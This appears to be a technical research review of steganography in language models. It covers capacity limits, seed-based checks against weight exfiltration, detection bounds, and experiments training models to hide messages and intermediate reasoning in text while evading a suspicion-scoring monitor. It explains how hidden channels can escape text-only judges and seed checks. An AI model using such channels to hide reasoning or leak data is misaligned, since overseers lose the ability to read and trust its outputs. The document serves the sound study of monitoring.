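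A developer could reduce the entropy by lowering the temperature, which makes the sampler favour likely tokens more strongly, but this can hurt the model's performance. When Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at the uncertain tokens, the model's results on AIME fell considerably more than when they lowered it only at the others. Training with rewards for correct answers left most of the uncertain points in place. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions that were among the most uncertain fifth before this training were still among them afterwards.

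### Software and models as senders

All these limits assume that the sender picks the tokens. A program that runs a model can do this by reading the model's probabilities and using the hidden message, instead of chance, to choose among the tokens. A hacker who controlled a company's server could use such a program to smuggle out stolen data inside ordinary answers, without any deception by the model.

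A model that wants to hide its own intermediate results has less control. It can only set the probabilities, and an outside sampler then draws the token at random. What gets through is

I(M;X) = H(X) − H(X|M).

H(X) is the entropy of the distribution a reader without the code would expect to see, which is the average over all possible messages. H(X|M) is the average entropy that remains once the message is fixed, and it comes entirely from the sampler's randomness. H(X|M) can be zero when software picks the tokens, but when a model relies on an outside sampler, it is zero only if the model gives a single token all the probability at every step.

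Suppose a model can write either "big" or "large", and on average it uses each half the time. It wants to pass on one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it always writes "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, the word carries one full bit. If it makes "big" only 60% likely for 0 and 40% likely for 1, the word carries

1 − h(0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits.

| Probability of the word that matches the message | Bits per choice | Choices needed per bit |
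|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | – |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that 150 of the 750 tokens on a page offer a choice like this. A model that fully controls each of them could pass on 150 bits, while one that tilts each to 60/40 could pass on about four. To pass on many hidden bits, a model would need either strong control over its wording or a great deal of text.

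Lowering the temperature leaves software less entropy to use, but it also removes noise from the signals a model sends itself. At the normal temperature, a word chosen with a 60/40 tilt carries 0.03 bits. At half that temperature, the tilt becomes about 69/31 and the word carries 0.11 bits. At zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the word carries one full bit. A developer who lowers the temperature to shrink the hidden capacity could therefore make a model's own signals clearer.

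The measured entropies also don't limit a model in the way they limit software. Researchers calculate them from the model's probabilities, which already reflect anything the model has worked out internally. If a hidden value determines whether the model writes "big" or "large", the model gives one of the words a probability near 100%. The measured entropy is then near zero, although the word carries a full bit to anyone who knows the code. For a model acting as sender, the measurements correspond to H(X|M), the noise, not H(X). The half of Qwen3-8B's tokens with almost no entropy are probably just predictable, as word endings and code fragments are, but the entropy figures alone cannot show this.

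An upper limit on H(X) requires predictions from a source without access to the hidden value. Suppose a trusted model that cannot decode the message predicts the same text, giving each token x a probability q(x). Its average surprise, the mean of −log₂ q(x), is never lower than H(X), so it is an upper limit on how much information the text could hide. For example, if the trusted model gives two possible words equal probability, its average surprise is one bit per choice, which is enough to cover the case where the hidden message fully determines the word. The limit is loose if the trusted model predicts this kind of text poorly.

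### Checking the output against a known random seed

An operator can check whether software has interfered with the sampling. A sampler takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so the same probabilities and the same seed should always produce the same token. The operator can record the seed, run a trusted copy of the model over the finished text and compare each token with the one the seed should have produced. The copy can check all positions in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the text again.

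If computers reproduced their calculations exactly, this would leave the software with no choice, and its hidden capacity would drop from the full entropy to zero. In practice, the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, and tiny differences can change which token the model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. Special software can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware, but many companies use a mixture of chips and programs.

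Even so, a known seed leaves little room. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched on a re-run, and where they did not, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a limit on the hidden rate. If a share p of positions are open to doubt and each of these has q acceptable tokens, the software can send at most about

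p × log₂ q bits per token.

With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this is 0.02 bits per token, or 15 bits per page. The limit assumes that the receiver does not know the seed and that the software has no time to search through many possible texts for one with more open positions. Rinberg and colleagues call the figures for p and q a simplification and note that an attacker might find prompts that create more doubtful positions.

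They are concerned with the theft of a model's weights, which are far too large to leak quickly through a narrow channel. In their tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced what a hacked server could leak to less than 0.5% of what it could leak by filling all its traffic with stolen data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. A thief already limited to the entropy of normal text would be slower to begin with, so the check would slow them by a smaller factor.

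Small secrets are harder to protect. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed on honest re-runs of four models. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch doesn't prove a leak. Their method adds up evidence over many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught every simulated leak by a sender who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers across models. A sender who knew the seed could imitate ordinary mismatches. On one model, such a sender went undetected for 250 answers while leaking 0.03 bits per token, or about 23 bits per page. The researchers conclude that checks of this kind can limit how much information leaks this way but cannot stop it entirely.

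An operator without the seed can only test whether the text is statistically normal, and a perfectly secure scheme passes every such test. Simpler deviations can also pass some of these tests. Karvonen and colleagues ran compressed versions of a model and adjusted the temperature until the average surprise of the output matched the original model's. A detector based on average surprise then did little better than guessing, but checking against a known seed still worked.

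None of this stops a model from encoding information in its own probabilities. The trusted copy has the same weights, so it has the same 60/40 preference for "big" over "large" and, with the same seed, picks the same word, so every token matches. The check can establish that the text is what this model would have written, including any hidden message. Rinberg and colleagues accordingly say that their method offers no defence if leaking information is the model's own intended behaviour.

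The seed can even help someone read such a message. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "big" if the number is below the probability of "big". That probability is 0.6 for one message and 0.4 for the other, so the messages produce different words only when the number is between 0.4 and 0.6. A reader who has the code and knows the number learns the whole bit in those 20% of cases and nothing in the rest. That averages 0.2 bits per choice, nearly seven times the 0.03 bits available without the seed. A model rereading its own reasoning normally has no access to the seed, so it is limited to the lower figure.

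## When can an observer tell that text carries a hidden message?

Eve has to decide whether each text she reads is ordinary or carries a hidden message, which statisticians call a hypothesis test. Flagging an ordinary text is a false alarm, and passing a text that carries a message is a miss. She could avoid every miss by flagging everything, or every false alarm by flagging nothing, so a detector has to be judged on both error rates. How low she can get both rates depends on how much hiding a message changes the text.

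### Relative entropy and Cachin's bound

Let P(y) be the probability of a text y in ordinary writing, and Q(y) its probability when there is a message inside. Cachin measures the mismatch between them by relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / Q(y)).

If Alice uses all four openings equally often instead of in her usual 70-10-10-10 split, the relative entropy is 0.64 bits per letter. If she keeps to her usual split, it is zero, which Cachin defines as perfect security. He calls a scheme ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε.

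No calculation on a text can increase the relative entropy, and Eve's verdict is the result of such a calculation. If α is the share of ordinary texts she flags and β the share of messages she misses, then

α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β) ≤ D(P‖Q).

The left side is the relative entropy between her verdicts on ordinary texts and her verdicts on texts with a message. If D is zero, she must flag both equally often and might as well guess. If she allows no false alarms, the formula becomes

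β ≥ 2^(−D).

The bound applies to every detector that sees only the text. In their review of the field, *Information Forensics and Security*, Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) therefore treat relative entropy as the limit on the best detector a warden could build.

Small mismatches add up over a long text. Suppose ordinary text uses "big" and "large" equally often, while text with a hidden message uses "big" 51.9% of the time. The relative entropy is then about 0.001 bits per choice. With one such choice per token, the total over 10,000 tokens is about 10 bits. A detector with no false alarms would therefore miss the message with a probability of at least 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

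Real detectors may do much worse than this minimum. If every token adds a small, independent piece of evidence, the total follows a bell curve, so we can estimate how well the best detector would do with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Tokens | Total mismatch | Minimum misses with no false alarms | Misses by the best detector with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 (one page) | 0.75 bits | 59% | 90% |
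| 2,500 | 2.5 bits | 18% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | 0.1% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 20 bits | 0.0001% | 0.2% |

A mismatch that is nearly invisible on one page is therefore fairly easy to find in thirteen pages if the detector knows P and Q exactly.

### Observers with limited computing power

Cachin's bound allows Eve unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, asked instead what an efficient observer could detect. The 2009 journal version by Hopper and colleagues defines security through a game. The warden picks messages and submits them to a sealed box. The box either hides her messages in text, using a secret random key, or ignores them and returns ordinary text of the same length. She knows how the scheme works and can draw as much ordinary text as she has time for. She then has to guess which kind of box she has. Her advantage is

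|Pr(she answers "message" when there is one) − Pr(she answers "message" when there is none)|,

or 1 − β − α in the earlier notation. A scheme is secure if no warden with limited time and a limited number of tries can achieve more than a tiny advantage.

Hopper and colleagues prove that messages can be hidden undetectably if two conditions hold, and that both conditions are necessary. First, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, must exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, though nobody has proved it. Second, the sender must be able to sample ordinary text that continues whatever she has already written. This is necessary because anyone who can hide messages undetectably can already produce text that passes for ordinary. Their construction also needs text that regularly has more than one plausible continuation.

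If these conditions hold, no efficient detector can catch every scheme. Software that controls a language model easily meets the second condition. The theorem does not establish whether a model could carry out such a scheme unaided in its own reasoning.

### The square root law

In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, a talk mostly about hiding messages in images, Ker (2010) doubts that perfect security is realistic. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, and a sender who instead draws samples until one fits the message can send very little. If the output doesn't exactly match the distribution of ordinary content, the amount that is safe to send grows only with the square root of the space available, so four times as much text can safely carry only twice as much hidden information.

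A hidden message shifts the statistics of a text in one direction, while random variation partly cancels out. Suppose a text offers 10,000 choices between "big" and "large". In ordinary text, each word appears half the time, and the number of times "big" appears typically varies by about 50 (one standard deviation). Suppose also that the choices carrying the message favour "big" 60% of the time. If the sender uses 500 of them, "big" appears about 50 extra times, which an observer cannot reliably tell from chance.

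In a text with 40,000 choices, the normal variation is about 100, so Alice can use 1,000 choices at the same risk, twice as many as before. If she kept using 5% of them, or 2,000, the excess would be 200, twice the normal variation. With a million choices, using 5% would produce an excess of 5,000 against a normal variation of 500, so Eve would almost certainly notice.

Relative entropy gives the same result. For small changes, it grows with the square of the share of positions that Alice uses. If she uses m positions out of n, the total is roughly

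D ≈ c × n × (m/n)² = c × m²/n,

where c depends on how much each used position differs from ordinary text. To keep D constant, m must grow with √n. Ker proves a sharp divide in the simple case of independent symbols. If m grows faster than √n, a detector can become as accurate as desired. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. The key that tells Bob where to look must also grow at least in proportion to the message.

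Words in a text are not independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the proof to sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, which is closer to language but still much simpler. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested the law experimentally, using four detection methods with messages and covers of various sizes, and found close agreement.

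### Why other models allow linear growth

Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, state that it holds for any method of hiding or detection. That is too broad, because a perfectly secure scheme leaves no mismatch to accumulate, so its safe payload grows in proportion to the text's length. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, advise taking the law "with a pinch of salt" and trace the dispute to differing views of which schemes are realistic.

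Their own results show that the amount of text that can be safely hidden also depends on what the observer knows. In their model, Alice hides a transmission to Bob in the noise of a communication line, and the warden listens through a noisier line than Bob's. If everyone knows the exact noise levels, the safe payload grows with the square root of the transmission's length. If they know only a range for each level, it can grow linearly, because the warden cannot tell a faint signal from a slightly noisier line.

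The square root law therefore assumes that hiding a message makes the text differ statistically from ordinary text, and that the observer knows ordinary text precisely enough to measure the difference. If either assumption fails, the amount of information that can be hidden without detection can grow linearly with the length of the text.

Growth can also fall between the two. In experiments from *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025), a sender spread a message over up to 16,000 images, using a detector to choose images where changes barely showed. The safe payload grew roughly as n^0.85. Dworetzky and Fridrich attribute this to a substantial share of the images in which changes hardly affected the detector's output. When the sender and warden used different detectors, the exponent generally fell, even if the sender's detector was the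 better one. These figures describe safety from particular trained detectors, so a better detector could lower them.

| Situation | Growth of safe payload | With four times the space |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match to ordinary text | n | 4 times |
| Imperfect match, observer knows ordinary text exactly | √n | 2 times |
| Signal hidden in noise of uncertain strength | n | 4 times |
| Images chosen with a detector's help | about n^0.85 | 3.2 times |

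Whether an observer can detect a hidden message in a language model's text depends on what kind of text the observer expects. In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) hid random messages in text from GPT-2, an early language model. The relative entropy between this text and GPT-2's ordinary output was only 0.00000004 nats. They could not compare it with human language, because the true distribution of human language is unknown. An observer expecting human prose might notice GPT-2's peculiarities, but one expecting GPT-2's prose would find almost no difference. Reasoning text is already model output, so software that controls the sampling can match the expected text very closely, and the amount it can safely hide can grow almost linearly with the length of the text.

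A model hiding its own intermediate results might also leave no mismatch. If each choice between "big" and "large" signals a new bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, the model can favour "big" 60/40 for one value and "large" 60/40 for the other. "Big" still appears half the time, in no pattern that Eve can see, however much text she reads. If training also raised the overall share of "big" to 51.9%, only someone who knew that the share should be 50% could detect the mismatch, given enough text.

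### The missing reference sample

Nobody has a baseline for what a model's reasoning looks like when it carries no hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, call the search for one circular, because researchers would need the baseline to identify the clean reasoning they would build it from.

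Comparing the text with the model's own past output does not help if hidden content is a normal part of the model's reasoning, because the past output contains it too. P and Q are then the same, so the relative entropy is zero however much the text hides.

Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, normal reasoning varies between models and training methods. Suppose two honest models differ by 0.1 bits per token. After 100 tokens, the difference adds up to 10 bits, which the hidden message in the first example took 10,000 tokens to produce. A detector calibrated on one model would flag the other almost immediately. An earlier version of the same model might be closer, but the comparison would pick up every change from later training, including harmless changes of style.

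The problem is much smaller when the suspected sender is software on a hacked server, because the operator can use a trusted copy of the model as the reference. Laboratory tests avoid the problem because the researchers create the messages themselves and know which texts are clean. Even so, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), most methods that generate text around a hidden message can work with large language models, but most detection methods do not yet have versions for them.

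Searching for particular codes does not require a sample of clean text, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the text has no hidden message. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, asked models to hide messages under given rules and then checked 7,200 responses. The researchers knew every message and rule, whereas anyone monitoring a deployed model would know neither. Even with this advantage, their original checks missed some of the patterns the models had used. After adding more checks, they could reconstruct messages from such patterns in 706 responses.

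### Judging text by how suspicious it looks

A common alternative is to have a second language model read the reasoning and rate how suspicious or illegible it seems. This requires no reference sample, but the judge still relies on a notion of normal text that comes from its training and instructions. Anwar and colleagues argue that this approach fails because strange wording, which some deployed models produce, may be a harmless by-product of training, while text with a hidden message may look entirely normal.

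Cachin's bound also applies to a judge that sees only the text, so even a very capable judge can do no better than guess whether a perfectly secure scheme is in use. Detecting one requires evidence from outside the text, such as how the text affects a reader's behaviour.

A judge may overlook a statistical mismatch because text can read well despite it. Ziegler and colleagues asked people whether sentences with hidden messages were plausible continuations of news articles. A rival method did slightly, though not significantly, better than theirs despite a larger mismatch. Their own method matched GPT-2 most closely at about four bits per word, but its sentences were convincing only at about one bit per word, with settings that increased the mismatch. A judge that reads for sense would probably miss the mismatch too, since it can't tell from any single sentence that "big" appears 51.9% of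 the time.

Judges also usually score one piece of reasoning at a time. In the example with 0.001 bits per token, even the best detector would miss the message on 90% of single pages. Adding up the evidence over many pages would help, but only if the judge's score responds at least slightly to the real mismatch.

False alarms limit how useful a judge is, even when the code is fairly obvious. Suppose one text in 1,000 carries a message, and a judge catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of clean texts. Only about 8% of the texts it flags will contain a message.

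Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, measured this trade-off with a detector that scored text using two small language models. They tested 104 responses, each with a clean version and a version that hid a message in its choice of synonyms. Rewriting every response stopped the receiver from recovering the full message in 103 cases. Rewriting only the responses flagged by the detector, when it was set to raise few false alarms, stopped recovery in one case. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages but also altered 35 of the 104 clean responses. They calibrated the detector with text from the same models that they knew was clean, which nobody monitoring a model's real reasoning would have.

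Suspicion scores are more useful for detecting encoded reasoning, because a judge can notice strange words without being able to decode them. Someone would still have to find out whether those words contribute to the reasoning, and a low score is only weak evidence that ordinary-looking text contains no hidden message.

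## Can current models store messages and compute inside innocuous text?

Language models can often hide a short message in ordinary-looking text when a prompt supplies the message. They are much worse at using such text to work out something new. In the tests so far, they have done this only after long fine-tuning or when the visible task left many arbitrary choices.

### Early tests

In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov and colleagues (2025) asked commercial models to hide 24-bit messages. Accuracy reached 65% at best, and most messages went undetected. Open models that the researchers trained to encode messages reached up to 60% accuracy on messages of only four bits. The researchers call these abilities rudimentary, though explicit encoding instructions improved them markedly. Twenty-four bits is about three characters of plain text, far less than the hundreds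 of bits that software could hide on a page.

In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025) also found that leading models could sometimes pass hidden messages. They then tested whether the models could hide computation in their text. A model had to track a two-state system through 3 to 12 updates while answering an unrelated request. GPT-4.5 named the right final state 75.6% of the time with one code and 75.5% with another, compared with 72.1% when the prompt didn't ask it to encode anything. The researchers took this gain of about 3.5 points as an early sign of hidden reasoning.

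Schulz and colleagues doubt this interpretation. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the encoding instructions explained the state-tracking task a second time, which the comparison prompt did not. Adding only this second explanation to the comparison prompt raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. Once both prompts had it, one of the codes no longer helped any model. The other still helped two, by 3.7 points for GPT-5-nano and 5.3 for Qwen3-235B in a larger follow-up.

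This remaining gain was real, but it did not come from the code. When the researchers decoded the answers, they recovered the hidden states no more often than by guessing. Qwen3-235B wrote about the same number of sentences that could carry a state whether it had to record three states or twelve. Asking for a full ordinary answer before the final state brought no improvement, so extra room for latent computation did not cause the gain either. Schulz and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the instruction to encode led the models to go through the updates one at a time as they wrote, even though they recorded nothing.

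*NEST* (2026), a study of whether models can hide their reasoning, also found little sign of hidden computation. In one of its two experiments, calculating inside innocuous text brought no significant gain over filler text. In the other, which tested embedding without calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 embedded 92% of the individual numbers correctly but got the whole sequence right only 54% of the time, because one error spoils a sequence. If errors are independent, a model that gets 92% of numbers right will get seven in a row right about 56% of the time. Errors would do more damage in a hidden calculation, where each step uses the previous result and one wrong value can corrupt all later ones.

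### Comparing the three behaviours

Schulz and colleagues tested steganographic messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning, using three methods of teaching these skills: examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on finished answers. In steganographic reasoning, the model had to answer an ordinary request while secretly doing a separate calculation, and use a supplied code to record the intermediate results in its answer. In messaging, it received those results instead of having to calculate them. In encoded reasoning, it still had the calculation and the code, but no request to answer.

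The ordinary requests were real questions from chatbot users, short algebra problems, or a packing problem. One secret calculation was the running sum from earlier sections, reduced to its remainder after division by two or three. The other was a simpler version of the cup problem, in which the model tracks a ball under one of five cups. A model needs written steps to follow a long enough sequence of cup moves, so success on such sequences is better evidence that it used its text. Most of the codes used small variations in formatting, which can be added to any text, but the packing problem had its own code.

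The models did all this in their visible answers, with their separate reasoning text switched off. Models have limited control over their reasoning text, so if they had been tested there, they might have failed only because they could not follow the instructions about that text.

GPT-5-mini, acting as a monitor, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for content that did not seem to serve the request, and the researchers counted answers scoring 3 or less as covert. At least 94% of unaltered answers met this standard, compared with at most 4% of answers with obvious insertions, except for one subtler kind of insertion, where 15% did. The standard is fairly weak because the monitor had no description of the code. With one, it could have decoded the formatting directly.

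Schulz and colleagues measured how many intermediate values they could decode from the text ("encoding accuracy") and how often the model's final result was right. To account for latent computation, they compared the final results with the same model's results when it wrote no steps.

### Prompting frontier models

Eight models received a description of the code and two worked examples, then had to encode sequences of ten values. Each value had five possibilities, so a full message contained about 23 bits, close to the size Karpov and colleagues used. Several models could encode the values covertly when the prompt supplied them. Gemini 3.5 Flash encoded 87% of the values correctly, with an average suspicion score of 1.2.

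When the models had to compute the values themselves, their answers were accurate or covert, but almost never both. They typically encoded the first few values correctly and did no better than guessing on the rest. In messaging, accuracy stayed near 100% at every position, so the models had not lost track of the code or run out of text. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few values latently and then encoded them, which is only messaging. To get further, the models would have had to decode a value from the text and use it to calculate the next one.

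On the cup problem, none of the eight models found the ball more often by hiding the steps than by answering immediately. Only GPT-5.5 gained from encoded reasoning. It could do messaging from a description alone and learned encoded reasoning after a few examples, but five examples were not enough for it to learn steganographic reasoning.

The easier two-state problem produced one apparent exception. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all 49 of its covert attempts, compared with 45 out of 50 without written steps. This is weak evidence, because the model already solved the problem most of the time without them, and the researchers had tested many combinations of models and codes.

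### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a higher reward. Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to hide five values of the two-state problem in answers to algebra questions. If a is the encoding accuracy and s the monitor's suspicion score, the main part of the reward was

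reward = a × (1.1 − 0.1s).

A perfectly accurate answer earned 1 if the monitor found nothing odd and 0.1 if the monitor was as suspicious as possible. Finishing in the right format earned a small bonus.

The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps, with near-perfect accuracy on both. Its encoding accuracy in steganographic reasoning was still only 69% after 760 steps. That sounds like partial success, since guessing gives 50%, but a model that gets the first two values right and guesses the other three would average

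(1 + 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 70%.

The results by position fit this explanation. The trained model always encoded the first value correctly and was close to guessing from the third onwards, much like the models that had only been prompted.

The model learned messaging under the same penalty, so pressure to stay covert did not cause the failure. An awkward code does not fully explain it either, because steganographic reasoning also lagged in another set of runs where the model designed its own codes. In those runs, a fresh copy of the model tried to recover ten hidden values. It recovered 98% of the values from encoded reasoning after 100 training steps and 99% from messages after 140. From steganographic reasoning, it recovered between 54% and 59% by step 100 and had not improved by step 280.

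### Fine-tuning on finished examples

Reinforcement learning can fail because the model never produces the right behaviour, so there is nothing to reward. Fine-tuning avoids this by training the model on answers that already contain correctly encoded steps. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, until they encoded 95% of values correctly or the training budget ran out. All six learned encoded reasoning within 200 training steps. The table shows how many they needed for the other two behaviours.

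| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, steganographic reasoning | Cup problem, messaging | Cup problem, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
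| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in 6 of the 11 combinations, where it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. The difficulty of the calculation does not explain which combinations worked. gpt-oss-120B learned to hide the cup problem in 1,900 steps but failed to learn the simpler running sum in 10,000. The two problems used different formatting codes, so the code may have mattered more than the calculation.

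Some of the failures are only weak evidence that the models can't do these tasks, because the runs were short. Inkling, the largest model, got only twice as many steps as it had needed for messaging. Qwen also got only twice its messaging steps on the cup problem, though it had needed about twenty times as many for the running sum.

Progress was also uneven. For its first 4,300 steps on the running sum, Qwen never encoded all nine values in a sequence correctly. At around step 9,500 it did so less than 10% of the time, but about 900 steps later it passed 90%. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 9,000 would have concluded that the model could not learn the task, and a developer who tested only for complete hidden calculations would have had little warning before the ability appeared.

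### A task full of arbitrary choices

The results were very different when the visible task was a packing problem. The model had to find the most valuable selection of items that a bag could hold, given each item's weight and worth. Its instructions were to try a series of random selections and report the best one. Since it does not matter much which selections the model tries, these choices can carry hidden values without making the answer worse.

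Schulz and colleagues gave nine models eight worked examples and a two-state problem with 24 updates. GPT-5.5 encoded the 24 states with 100% accuracy and gave the right final state 92% of the time. When it had to answer without writing anything, it was right only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Most of the other models were guessing after the first few updates, and the best of the others, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, was guessing by about the twelfth.

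Some of the gain might have come from the extra text instead of the hidden values. When GPT-5.5 answered without hidden steps, it also wrote no packing list, so it had less text in which to compute. Filler text can help with work that a model can do in parallel, and this task allows that because the final state depends only on whether the number of changes is odd or even. A fairer comparison would have GPT-5.5 write an ordinary packing list before answering.

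Training also worked much faster on this task. Under reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model went from guessing to encoding nine states perfectly in about twenty steps, and its average suspicion score fell from 3.3 to 1.2. The larger model, fine-tuned on a running sum of nine numbers, reached 99% encoding accuracy after 50 steps. Messaging was still easier, with 100% accuracy at the first check, after 25 steps.

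In most of these runs, the reward or the training examples covered each hidden value. Ordinary training is unlikely to do that, because developers usually reward only a correct result. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final state and keeping the penalty for suspicion. The smaller Qwen model averaged 54% on the final state and learned nothing useful in 40 steps. The larger one reached 100% by step 30, and its encoding accuracy also rose to 100%, although it was not rewarded for the intermediate values.

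This result is the most worrying in the study, but it has two limits. The prompt had already described the code, so the model only had to discover that using it helped. The answers also did not meet the researchers' standard for covert text, which set a suspicion score cutoff of 3. Scores averaged 5.2 and were still around 4, though falling, when training stopped.

Schulz and colleagues warn that AI agents make many similar choices in their work, such as what to name the variables in a program. They recommend that monitors watch these choices especially closely.

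### Corrupting a hidden value

To find out whether a model uses its hidden record, the researchers changed one value in it and let the model continue from there. Suppose a model is adding 5, 8, 2 and 7 and recording the remainder when each running total is divided by three. The correct record is 2, 1, 0, 1. If someone changes the second remainder from 1 to 2, a model that relies on the record will add 2 to the wrong remainder and write 1, then add 7 and write 2. A model that computes the sum internally, without relying on the record, will still write 0 and 1.

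| Second remainder | What the model does next | Third remainder | Fourth remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | Either method | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (changed) | Calculates from the record | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (changed) | Recalculates from the inputs | 0 | 1 |

Schulz and colleagues applied this test to eight training runs in which the model had learned steganographic reasoning. They inserted an error 20 times at each of nine positions.

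The smaller Qwen model that had learned the running sum by fine-tuning showed the clearest change of method. When the error was in the first position, only 2.5% of the later values carried it forward. The share rose to 8%, 19% and 45% for errors in the second, third and fourth positions, and to between 80% and 95% for later ones. The model seems to recalculate short sums internally and rely on its record for longer ones. The change comes after three or four steps, roughly where the unsuccessful models began to guess. These two separate kinds of evidence suggest that the models can compute only a few steps without using the text.

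The other results are harder to interpret, partly because a guess can match either the true record or the corrupted one. A guess would match the corrupted record half the time with two possible values, a third of the time with three, and a fifth of the time with five.

| Model and task | Later values that followed the error | Later values that returned to the true record | Expected from guessing, for each |
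|---|---|---|---|
| Two packing runs, reinforcement learning | 84% and 71% | – | 50% |
| Inkling-Small, running sum | 53% | 24% | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, running sum | 28% | 43% | 33% |
| Inkling-Small, cup problem | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B, cup problem | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, cup problem | 32% | 31% | 20% |

In the two packing runs and both of Inkling-Small's runs, the model followed the error much more often than it would have by guessing, so it probably used the record. Nemotron-3-Super's results on the running sum are close to what guessing would produce. It may have recalculated some values, or the change may have confused it. Inkling-Small had the same training on the same sum, so the task alone does not determine whether a model uses its record.

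These averages give extra weight to early errors, because an error in the first position has eight values after it and an error in the eighth has only one. Errors in the first four positions account for 26 of the 36 later values in each set. Models can recalculate most easily at these positions, so the averages probably understate how much models use the record later on. In the cup problem, the share that followed the error rose from about 20% for errors in the first position to between 65% and 80% for errors in the last positions.

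A more basic limit of the test is that the model would not normally write a record with an error in it, so its response to one may not reflect how it normally works. The experiment shows which one the model follows when the record and the latent calculation disagree, but a model could use both when they agree, or use the record only as a check.

The cup problem does not settle the question either, because nine moves may be few enough for a model to track latently. The small transformers of He and colleagues tracked far longer sequences that way. Schulz and colleagues therefore say they have good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models reason through the text.

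### Too much for one forward pass

Models struggle to combine messaging and encoded reasoning, even if they learn each easily. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this is because the combination requires the model to do too much in a single forward pass, meaning one run through its layers to produce one token.

| Behaviour | Read the last value | Calculate the next one | Encode it | Continue the visible answer |
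|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steganographic reasoning in the packing task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |

In ordinary text, a model has to choose the next word of a sensible answer while also decoding the last value, updating it and encoding the result. The packing task removes most of the work of choosing a sensible word at the points that matter, because any selection is acceptable. Steganographic reasoning then becomes almost the same as encoded reasoning, which models learn quickly. On this account, fine-tuning on ordinary text takes so long because the model has to develop new internal mechanisms to choose words, decode, update and encode at the same time.

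The hypothesis fits the main pattern, but the experiments were not designed to test it. It does not explain, for instance, why gpt-oss-120B learned one combination of problem and code but not the other. A direct test could leave several words of ordinary text between encoded values, so that the model can do the jobs at different tokens. If the hypothesis is right, this should make steganographic reasoning easier to learn. Researchers could also look inside a successful model for the layers that read and update the hidden value.

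### What the results mean for stronger models

Schulz and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on what models can learn, because their conditions were unusually favourable. The models had explicit instructions, a code and, in most cases, feedback on every hidden value. The calculations were also far simpler than a plan to escape human control would be. Whether models start to hide their reasoning without such help is a separate question, but they are unlikely to do so reliably if they cannot learn to with help.

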